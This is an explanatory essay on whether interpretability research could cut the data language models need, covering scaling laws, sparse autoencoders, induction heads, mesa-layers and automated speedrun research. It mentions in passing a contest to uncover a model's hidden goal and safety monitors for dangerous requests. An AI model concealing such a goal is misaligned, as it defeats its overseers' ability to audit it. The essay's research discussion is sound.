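# Could interpretability lead to AI training that needs far less data?

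## What data efficiency means and what interpretability finds

Data efficiency describes how much training data a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, train on trillions of words, whereas a child learns a language from perhaps a hundred million. Text is also becoming scarcer relative to computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the shortage is worse in mathematics, programming and smaller languages.

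Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained models. Its mechanistic branch tries to reconstruct the computations a network performs. AI safety has motivated much of that work, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also lists better training among the field's goals. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding parameters, data and computation is running into bottlenecks, and that further progress has to draw on knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms. How much data such knowledge could save is an open question, and discussing it requires a common measure of the saving.

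### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. During training, it receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable next time. Developers repeat this over an enormous collection of text in a stage called pretraining. In shorter stages afterward, they adapt the model to a particular subject or teach it to follow instructions.

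Loss measures a model's error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Researchers average the loss over text that was not in the training set, and lower is better. An average loss of 3.17 is about the uncertainty of choosing among 24 equally likely tokens.

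Loss is a reasonable stand-in for what people want from a model. Kim and colleagues selected their training recipes by loss alone, then ran the resulting models on three question-answering tests. The models with lower loss also made fewer mistakes.

### The data efficiency multiplier

Suppose that an ordinary training method and a new one can both reach the same loss L. The data efficiency multiplier is the ratio of the data they need to get there:

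multiplier = D_ordinary(L) / D_new(L)

Kotha and Liang (2026) give the same definition in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. A k-fold improvement in data efficiency means that the old method would need k times as much data to match the new one.

Many papers report a percentage reduction in data, which has to be converted to a multiplier. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 1.38 billion parameters with an extra signal taken from the internals of another model. It matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens. That is 0.785 times the data, so the multiplier is 1/0.785, or about 1.27. Halving the data would give a multiplier of 2, and cutting it by 90% would give a multiplier of 10.

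Researchers seldom have an ordinary model that happens to land on exactly the right loss, so they estimate the ratio from a scaling law, a formula fitted to a series of training runs. For a model large enough that its size does not hold it back, the law takes this form:

L(D) = E + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data, because the preceding text rarely determines the next word. The second term is the part of the loss that more data can remove. B sets its size, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as D grows. Lovelace and colleagues explain the fuller version, which has a third term for the loss added by having too few parameters. To find a multiplier, researchers fit the law to the ordinary method, insert the loss that the new method reached, and solve for D. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses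 this procedure.

The exponent β determines how much a given data multiplier lowers the loss, and Kim and colleagues obtained values of 0.23 to 0.24. At 0.24, ten times more data divides the removable part of the loss by 10^0.24, or about 1.74. A new method with a multiplier of ten would therefore have to remove about 42% of that part without any extra data. At the same exponent, a multiplier of 1.27 corresponds to a reduction of about 6%.

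If two methods have the same floor and exponent, the multiplier is the same at every scale and equals (B_ordinary/B_new)^(1/β). If the new method has a larger exponent, its advantage eventually grows with the amount of data. A saving in a small experiment therefore may or may not carry over to a large one. Kim and colleagues found nearly equal floors and exponents for the three recipes they compared, and they predict that the better ones will keep their advantage. But they fitted their curves to four data sizes between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and commercial models use trillions.

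Here, "far more data-efficient" means reaching the same quality with a tenth of the data or less. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) warns, however, that two datasets with the same number of tokens can differ widely in diversity, redundancy and relevance. It recommends that researchers report how they selected their data as well as how much they used.

### Three things that people call "less data"

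Data efficiency can mean using fewer unique tokens in pretraining, fewer examples to adapt an existing model, or fewer human labels and judgements. A large saving in one of these may not reduce the need for the others.

**Unique pretraining tokens.** A model can train on the same text more than once, so 16 passes over 200 million unique tokens amount to 3.2 billion training tokens. Repetition helps for a while, but then the model starts to overfit, fitting peculiarities of its training text at the expense of performance on new text. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models for up to 16 passes and found that each additional pass did more damage than the one before. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) therefore treats fresh data and tokens derived from it separately in its scaling law.

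Kim and colleagues' best recipe needs fewer unique tokens but much more computation. They regularised training much more strongly than usual, trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, and averaged the models' predictions. They estimate that the multiplier would reach 5.17 with unlimited computation. The best group of models they trained reached 3.75.

Kotha and Liang trained small models on general web text, then adapted them to a target subject, such as mathematics or code, using 4 million tokens of that subject. Mixing some general text back in during the final stage made the models use the target data up to 1.87 times as efficiently. That multiplier applies only to the 4 million target tokens, out of 4 billion in the whole run.

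In a more striking case, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model from Meta's Llama family on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. By averaging eight such models, they beat the usual procedure on the full 73 billion tokens, which they report as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That is above ten, but it does not reduce the amount of text used to train the original Llama model.

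**Human labels and judgements.** Developers also pay people to label examples or compare a model's answers. If a company could produce an equally good assistant with 1,000 comparisons instead of 10,000, it would need a tenth as much of this human work, but pretraining would cost the same.

Data savings are also harder to measure when a method relies on a second, already trained model. Tack and colleagues took their extra signal from GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, and from a tool that other researchers had trained on its internals. The 21.5% saving covers only the new model's training data. A whole-pipeline count adds all the data used to train any helper whose outputs or internals the method reuses. Suppose ordinary training takes 1,000 billion tokens, and a new method takes 100 billion plus a helper trained on a separate 400 billion. The multiplier is then 10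 if only the new model's data is counted, and 2 if the helper's data is included.

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) applies this kind of accounting on a small scale. It studies pre-pretraining, a short first stage on artificial data, and counts the tokens from that stage when calculating the gain. People disagree about how much of a helper's data to count when many later models reuse it.

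### Features, sparse autoencoders and probes

Developers design the procedure that trains a model, but not the abilities that result. Sharkey and colleagues note that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those abilities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out these mechanisms from a network's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. In one common approach, similar to reverse engineering a machine, they divide the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them.

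Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and every layer adjusts those numbers by adding to them. Components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while feed-forward blocks process it at each position separately.

A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that stands for something recognisable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a simple case in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a neuron (a single number among the activations) that is high whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. If a researcher raises it by hand, the output should shift towards blue things. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers tend to look for directions in activation space, which are fixed combinations of many neurons that together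 track one concept. A popular explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, the hypothesis that networks hold more features than they have dimensions.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Zhang and colleagues liken to a microscope, is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small additional network that converts the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, one per candidate feature, almost all of them zero. It then has to rebuild the original activations as accurately as possible from the few nonzero entries. Tack and colleagues used a variant that keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

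A small SAE may yield one feature that is active for both meanings of "bank", while a larger one may yield separate features for "investment bank" and "river bank". According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs trained on identical data but started from different random settings often share fewer than half of their features, although the frequent and clear ones tend to recur. An SAE feature is thus a useful description of the activations, but weaker evidence that the network itself works in exactly those units.

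A probe, by contrast, tests for a property the researcher has already chosen. To find out whether a layer carries information about sentence length, a researcher can record the layer's activations for a few thousand sentences of known length and train a simple classifier on them to tell long sentences from short ones. If the classifier also succeeds on new sentences, the layer carries that information. Early studies used probes to look for sentence length and syntactic categories. Because probes need labelled examples of every property, they cannot find properties that nobody thought to look for. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information.

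### Circuits and the induction head

A circuit is a group of connected network parts that carry out an identifiable computation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies one that exists in language models of many sizes. The induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will come next.

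Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers:

1. The earlier head adds to each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came before.
2. The later one, the induction head proper, operates at the second "cat". It attends to the position that "cat" preceded, which holds "sat", and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

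The same steps then produce "on", "the" and "mat". Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens. No model could have memorised these sequences, so the circuit implements a general rule about repetition.

In-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has already read, appears unusually abruptly during training. To gauge this ability, Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Early in training the advantage was below 0.15 units of loss. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there, in both small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change caused a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

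Models past this point were much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They were worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues then tested whether the circuit causes the jump. Models with a single layer normally cannot form the circuit, and they never show the jump. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, the jump appeared, and in deeper models it came earlier. Switching off the induction heads in small models without feed-forward blocks removed almost all of the ability. For their largest models, the researchers had only correlations, with as few as 15 snapshots over the course of training.

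*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the role of induction heads in an artificial sequence task. Switching off all of them reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A model of 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it must have had another way to solve the task.

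However, Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many individual heads acquired the behaviour gradually, and only their combined effect looked sudden.

The rule can be stated in one sentence, but the models that Olsson and colleagues studied were trained on billions of tokens before they followed it reliably. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) partly explains the delay. It reports that, in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task, the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would make the training time about four times as long.

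## The case that understanding networks could cut data needs sharply

Someone who already knew the induction rule might be able to give it to a network with far less data than ordinary training needs to find it. The case for large data savings applies the same idea to much of what a network learns. Researchers would work out what training discovers, so that later training would not have to discover it from scratch. People hoped to improve networks by understanding them before today's language models existed, although the early advocates were not thinking about data.

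### From trial and error to deliberate design

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Olah confirmed that the account was accurate. He thought machine-learning researchers mostly try many techniques against a benchmark and keep whatever scores best. With much better tools for seeing inside networks, he thought, they could practise "deliberate design", finding out why a model works and using that knowledge to improve it. He compared the usual practice to building bridges by piling up wood. A builder who has never seen a structural analysis may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge.

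Hubinger asked whether this would also make AI more capable, and reported that Olah thought it probably would. The main uncertainty was whether people who understood networks could design better ones than automated search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best. If they could not, interpretability would still help people find faults in models but would not speed up progress.

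In the discussion under Hubinger's post, Olah described a "big gap in effectiveness" between principled design and the methods then in use. The best success Olah could name was a study of the checkerboard patterns that some networks leave in the images they generate. Even that had helped more with getting models to do what their builders intended than with improving benchmark scores.

Olah also hoped that people would give models feedback on how they reach an answer. Another participant, Wei Dai, thought this might amount to programming a model by nudging it, which is slow, and wondered whether Olah was assuming some future technique that learns from far fewer examples. If so, the plan would depend on that technique for its data efficiency.

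Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, made a bolder prediction in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). Soares argued that if the field understands AI systems well enough to make a real difference to safety, it will find serious capability improvements "before it saves us". Soares therefore wanted researchers to keep such insights private, but guessed that the field was not yet close to any that would significantly improve capabilities.

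The prediction is about the order of events if interpretability succeeds, and it covers all capabilities. One reader replied that only two papers, both from the same laboratory, seemed to have used interpretability to improve language models. The reader also relayed an argument for why that might change. Apart from scale, most advances had come from tinkering with network designs, which becomes more expensive as models grow. Studying how networks work could then become a cheaper source of ideas than tinkering, even if interpretability itself did not improve.

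### Turning comments into changes in a network

The most direct argument about data comes from Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability methods. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho compared interpretability to the microscope, which mattered to biology mainly because it made new methods possible. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes a method that interpretability could make possible. Goodfire announced the plan alongside a $150 million funding round, so the essay presents a commercial plan as well as an argument.

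McGrath describes ordinary training as guess-and-check. Developers choose data and an objective, train the model, test it, adjust the set-up and train again. During a run they can see the loss fall, but they cannot see what the model is learning from each example. McGrath wants to replace this with closed-loop control, in which a controller keeps measuring a system and correcting it. Interpretability would provide the measurements of what the model is learning.

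The argument about data starts with how little information a reward carries. In reinforcement learning, a common method for the later stages of training, the model attempts a task and receives a score. If the score is only "right" or "wrong", it carries at most one bit of information, even when the task is to write a long proof. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average score carries about 0.08 bits, because failure was nearly certain. For the longest reasoning tasks, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that the model receives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens it generates.

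A mathematician might instead write that the third line divides by a quantity that could be zero. This comment identifies the error and its location, but conventional training discards most of that information. The loss matters most where attempts are scarce. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel cites building a business and winning court cases, where the result may take months or years to arrive and no simulator can produce thousands more attempts.

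To use the comment, a training program has to find the part of the network that the comment concerns. McGrath gives the example of a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate speech, which gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can estimate which labelled features each training step would strengthen, and some of the labels will concern arithmetic and others pirate speech. If a user says "stop talking like a pirate", the program can keep the arithmetic changes and leave out the pirate ones. In practice, a language model would make this choice for every example, using a written statement of the developer's aims. McGrath calls the result "sample-efficient learning from natural language feedback".

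The pirate example also suggests a second way to save data. Any text contains accidental patterns, such as the author's favourite phrases, and a model learns those along with the intended lesson. Developers now collect datasets so large and varied that these accidents cancel out. If they could specify which lesson the model should take from each example, they would need fewer examples to rule out the accidental patterns.

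McGrath concedes that developers could remove the pirate speech in other ways, such as generating the same solutions in plain English. In McGrath's view, the advantage of intentional design is that it needs no additional data and works on individual examples during training. A fair test would therefore compare it with having a developer use the same comments to rewrite the training data, since outperforming training on the reward alone would show much less.

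In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath suggested that a model might learn from one sample what would otherwise take 100. McGrath offered the figure as an illustration and said that some versions of the method currently require substantially more computing. If the figure held, the data efficiency multiplier would be 100 for the training stage where the method was used.

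That stage comes after pretraining. McGrath expects most of the early benefit there because a pretrained model already has most of its internal features, so the tools have something to work on. Extending the method to pretraining would mean following features while they are still forming, which McGrath called a second extremely hard problem. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, guessed in the same interview that the method could begin to work partway through pretraining, but said nobody knows.

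The claim therefore applies only to adapting a model after pretraining. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and adapts it with another 10 billion. Cutting the adaptation data a hundredfold would reduce the total by only about 0.1%, though that could still be very valuable if the 10 billion tokens come from surgeons or lawyers.

The essay also answers an objection based on Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. McGrath says that Goodfire does not intend to write human ideas into networks by hand. The data would still determine what there is to learn, and extra computation would go into selecting from it. McGrath acknowledges that the techniques in the essay mostly shape simple behaviours, that the meaning of a feature can drift as training continues, and that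 researchers are only beginning to understand circuits well enough to design them.

### The learner inside a trained model

A different argument starts from in-context learning. If a prompt contains a few scrambled words next to their solutions, a large model will often unscramble the next one without any change to its weights. Teaching a model a new skill by changing its weights usually takes far more examples. So training, though slow, has produced a network that contains a faster way of learning, encoded entirely in weights that researchers can inspect. If they could extract this procedure, they might build it into a new network from the start or use it to improve training itself.

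In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman compares training to evolution, which took an enormous amount of experience to produce the human brain, and learning from a prompt to what a person does with that brain in a lifetime. On this view, comparing a child with a whole training run is a mistake, and the trained model is already the efficient learner people are looking for.

It is less certain whether learning from a prompt works better than ordinary training on the same material. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared the two by building new datasets and giving pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights. Overall, the models drew more flexible conclusions from the prompt. The researchers transferred some of this advantage to fine-tuning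 by adding inferences of the kind models make from a prompt to the training data, and the fine-tuned models generalised better. This method uses what models output when they learn from a prompt, and doesn't require anyone to understand how that learning works.

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) give a reason for caution in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with the same number of examples, and found that fine-tuned models could also do well on unfamiliar kinds of test. Earlier comparisons had favoured prompting but used models of different sizes.

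A more basic objection is that the examples in a prompt may only remind a model of a skill it acquired in pretraining, in which case there would be no general learner to extract. Such a learner is at least possible in theory. MIT's *Solving a machine-learning mystery* describes a proof that a large network can contain a small linear model and a simple algorithm that trains it, while the large network's own weights stay fixed. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that reading a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block's output as a particular change to the weights of its feed-forward part. The change is low-rank, so it can be described with far fewer numbers than the weights it alters. What a model learns from a prompt can therefore take the form of a weight change, as it does in training.

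The best example of reading out such a learner and reusing it is the work of von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences. In the simplest task each observation s is a list of numbers, and a hidden matrix turns it into the next one. To predict well, the model has to estimate the hidden matrix from the part of the sequence it has seen. The natural method is to look for the matrix Φ that minimises the total squared error so far:

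L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_(k+1) − Φ s_k‖², summed over k = 1 to t − 1

The prediction for the next observation is then Φ s_t. Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that transformers learn to do this, and worked out on paper how one could:

1. The first layer joins each observation to the one before it, which gives the later layers a set of input and output pairs. The earlier of the two heads in an induction circuit performs the same operation.
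2. Each later layer improves Φ a little by gradient descent, the method that trains the network itself. A single step replaces Φ with Φ − η∇L_t(Φ), where ∇L_t is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is the size of the step.

The trained networks fitted this account closely. Probes could recover the previous observation from the first layer's output. The weights of simplified one-layer networks carried out one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In a simplified six-layer network, 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 weights of each attention head with almost no loss. Standard three- and seven-layer transformers improved over a sequence just as three and seven steps of the paper algorithm did. The models also predicted new sequences well, so they cannot simply have recalled old ones.

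The researchers then put the algorithm back. If the layers are slowly approaching the best Φ, a layer that calculates it outright should do better. The best Φ has a known formula:

Φ = (Σ s_(k+1) s_kᵀ)(Σ s_k s_kᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹

Here λ controls a small penalty on large entries, and I is the identity matrix. The researchers built a "mesa-layer" that solves this problem in one pass. A network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer predicted better than a standard transformer with seven layers.

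This is what the optimists have in mind, but two features of the experiment limit what it shows. First, the researchers knew how the sequences arose and had a strong guess about the algorithm before they looked, whereas nobody has a comparable guess about most of what a language model does. Second, when they call the learned algorithm nearly optimal in sample efficiency, they mean it makes good use of the observations within one sequence. They did not show that the new network needs fewer training sequences.

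Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, applied the layer to real text. The original version was too slow and did worse on language, so they redesigned it. They then trained billion-parameter models of each design on the same 50 billion tokens, in the same order, and kept the rest of the architecture the same. The MesaNet matched a standard transformer in average prediction error, doing better early in a passage and worse later on. With 100 examples in the prompt, it solved 10.1% of word-scrambling puzzles against the transformer's 7.0%, but it scored 41.8% against 52.3% on tests of recalling information from the prompt.

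Roughly equal error from an equal number of tokens means a data efficiency multiplier close to 1. The designers mainly wanted a model that uses less memory on long texts, not to save data. Still, a mechanism that beat a much deeper network on artificial sequences gave no large data saving on language.

### What the case needs

For interpretability to reduce the need for data tenfold, four premises have to hold.

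1. Models spend much of their data on finding structure. Structure here means general procedures, such as the induction rule, as opposed to individual facts. No insight into a network's workings will tell it the population of Lisbon. For some tasks the possible saving is enormous: Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ERM*, note that a few examples are enough in principle to identify a short program, while gradient training can need exponentially many. The direct test is to give a learner the right structure in advance and count how many examples it then needs.

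2. Researchers can read the structure. Olah imagined translating a network into code that people can follow, even if the result were as long as the Linux kernel. Olah's colleague Gabriel Goh suggested a strict standard in the same discussion: the readable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy. The 16-number description comes near that standard for a toy network. Sparse autoencoders are much further from it, because their features depend partly on the random settings they start from. A looser, more practical test is whether developers choose better training data, or give better feedback, when they can see a model's internals than when they see only text and outputs.

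3. Developers can put the structure back. The mesa-layer does this through the architecture, and McGrath's selective updates would do it through training. Other experiments start a new network with patterns from a trained one, or train it first on artificial data that encourages the right circuits to form. Simply copying a trained model's weights is the comparison to beat, because it transfers everything the old model learned and requires no understanding at all.

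4. The gain survives scale. A large model with plenty of text may find the same structure unaided, in which case a head start is worth less and less as training goes on. Training runs at several sizes can show whether the multiplier holds up or shrinks towards 1. They also need a whole-pipeline count, because the structure has to come from a model that someone has already trained. If one such model serves a thousand successors, its data hardly matters to the total. If every new generation needs a fresh one, most of the saving could disappear.

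## The case that it will not

Training methods have improved greatly over the past decade, and interpretability appears to have contributed very little to those improvements. This is the simplest reason to doubt that interpretability will cut the need for data tenfold.

### The track record

In 2023 a reader of *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* commented that they knew of no case in which interpretability had led to any improvement. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Segerie later reviewed the post and softened several claims because sparse autoencoders had worked better than expected, but still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat the classical ones at a practical goal beyond toy problems.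 Even so, Segerie wrote in the same review that it would not be very surprising if interpretability led to a new paradigm that was "much more data efficient".

The largest gains in training efficiency so far came without studying the internals of trained networks. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the causes by changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Two large ones account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers replaced LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with transformers, and they began to train smaller models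 on more text, which is known as Chinchilla scaling. Chinchilla scaling saved computation by using more data, so it made the shortage of text worse.

These results don't entirely favour trial and error, either. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest loss and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one, so an idea like that can look unimpressive in the small experiments where most tinkering happens. Gundlach and colleagues also found that small gains combine badly. The improvements they tested should have multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain, but together they gave 7.9-fold. Combining modest data savings to reach a multiplier of ten faces the same problem. Ten savings of 1.27 each, the size Tack and colleagues reported, would multiply to about 10.9 only if none of them overlapped.

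The NanoGPT speedrun is an unusually well documented case of trial and error. In this public contest, people try to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published an analysis of the contest's history in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Shallow and moderate changes, such as tuning a setting or switching to a newer software library, made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas made it a further 1.5 times faster or so. One of the deeper ideas was Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights), which developers have since used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

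METR sorted the records by depth and by whether contributors had imported, adapted or invented the idea. It did not record whether anyone had looked inside a network first, so its count can't rule out a role for interpretability. The records also don't include failed attempts.

Much of the 31-fold speedup comes from faster software, which doesn't reduce the data needed. A newer track of the contest is more informative because it fixes the model and the data and counts training steps. Contestants have cut the count from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps to about 2,600. If every step uses the same amount of text, that is about a 1.27-fold saving in data. Tack and colleagues got the same saving by using another model's features. The two settings are too different to rank the approaches, but both savings are far below tenfold.

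AI agents now do some of this tinkering. METR found four records that credited an agent alongside a person. One of the agents had noticed that compiled code was silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 training runs on the newer track. They got the step count down to 2,930, against a human baseline of 2,990, mostly by tuning and combining published methods. When the researchers accepted only new ideas, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

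In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a larger experiment, in which 18 models worked without internet access. The best, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, 81.7% of the way to the human record. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method. The stronger ones stood out by rerunning experiments with borderline results and retesting old ideas whenever the rest of the recipe changed.

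Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks the complaint about the track record is unfair. Potts cites a 2013 method for inspecting image networks that helped its inventors build a record-setting classifier, extra "register" tokens that improved vision transformers, and language-model designs inspired by induction heads. But Potts also counts informal study of how networks learn as interpretability, a definition that covers nearly every improvement, including many that did not come from work on circuits or sparse autoencoders. Potts does not give a data saving for any of the examples.

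Richard Ngo, replying to Segerie's post, objected to judging new science by its results so far. Ngo pointed out that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. That is true, but people could use the same argument to excuse a lack of results in any young field.

A more specific reply concerns cost. METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Agents were more cost-effective than people only on budgets up to a limit that ranged from $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, so any understanding that ruled out bad experiments in advance would save a lot of money. And as agents become cheaper and better, they can run thousands of experiments on a network's internals as easily as on its optimizer.

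But automation works best on problems with a clear score. An agent working on the speedrun gets a usable result in a couple of minutes, while interpretability researchers still disagree about what counts as a good explanation. Goodfire proposes to judge its tools by whether they make training produce the intended result. If data savings were the score, agents could search for useful interpretability methods much as they now search for optimizers. Even then, the money might be better spent on searching for better optimizers directly.

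### The bitter lesson

A poor track record could just mean that the field is young. Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives a reason to expect the pattern to last. Sutton describes a cycle that AI research has gone through several times:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system.
2. The system improves, and they find the work satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.
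4. Someone makes a breakthrough with the opposite approach, using search or learning and a great deal more computation.

Chess researchers spent years encoding what strong players know, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The same pattern appeared in Go about twenty years later, when programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In the 1970s, speech researchers built systems using knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that did more computation outperformed them. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that people should build in only the methods that let a system discover things for itself.

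On this view, a researcher who finds a circuit and builds it into the next network is at the first step of the cycle. The mesa-layer looks like a small example, since it beat a much deeper transformer on artificial sequences but only matched transformers on real text. Segerie doubted that an architecture based on an interpretability finding would "stand out against the Bitter Lesson".

Sutton's argument, however, depends on computation becoming cheaper, and the supply of text is not growing nearly as fast. Built-in knowledge may be more useful when data is the limit. But general methods can also use extra computation to reduce the data needed. The Go programs generated their own games, and Kim and colleagues got more from a fixed amount of text by training several models on it. A sceptic can therefore argue that, when data is scarce, general methods like these will save more of it than anything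 researchers build in by hand.

Some built-in structure has also survived. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Its designers built in something very general about images and left the rest to learning. Interpretability would be consistent with Sutton's lesson if it turned up more ideas as general as convolution, rather than thousands of special rules.

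Potts gives an example of the first kind. Early transformers labelled each token with its absolute position in the text. Researchers studied the resulting representations, found the scheme's limits and replaced it with others that handle much longer passages. They did not have to build in any knowledge of language.

Sutton warns against agents that contain "what we have discovered". An algorithm read out of a trained network was discovered through learning rather than by researchers, but researchers can reuse only the parts they can recognise and describe.

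McGrath replies that intentional design steers learning and does not hand-code it. This places the method between a developer accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and a developer writing the whole program.

McGrath reports that the obvious approach to the pirate example soon stops working. When the direction in activation space that stands for pirate speech is removed from every update, the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. This fits Sutton's pattern, in which a fixed human decision loses to a learning process with plenty of computation. McGrath says that other algorithms avoid the problem by working with the training process, and expects them to make much better use of additional computation. If so, their advantage over ordinary training should hold up or grow in larger runs, whereas the advantage of built-in knowledge faded in Sutton's examples.

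### How much the tools can explain

Even if the approach is sound in principle, interpretability tools may not be good enough. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer whole models. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of this project would probably not succeed. Nanda used to see a small chance of an enormous benefit from interpretability, and now sees a high chance of a medium-sized one.

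Sparse autoencoders are a large part of the reason to doubt that interpretability will lead to training that needs far less data. Making a set of them for Google's Gemma 2 models took Nanda's team 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as training GPT-3. In the team's tests, simple probes detected harmful prompts better than the autoencoders did. The autoencoders also tend to produce odd features, such as one for words that start with E but are not "elephant". They have had successes, though. In one contest to uncover a model's hidden goal, the teams that had autoencoders won. Autoencoders seem most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for.

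Nanda believes that partial understanding is enough for many safety purposes. A monitor that catches most dangerous requests is valuable even if nobody can explain the rest of the model. Whether partial understanding is enough to reduce the data needed for training depends on how developers use it. Choosing better training examples may need only a rough idea of what a model has learned, but replacing a learned mechanism with a ready-made one requires a much more complete account.

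In one attempt to edit a model's knowledge, researchers changed it so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to Rome when asked how to visit. According to Nanda, they had added a much stronger signal on top of the stored fact rather than replacing it. When a later prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". The researchers had understood enough to change the output they were testing, but not enough to replace the fact cleanly.

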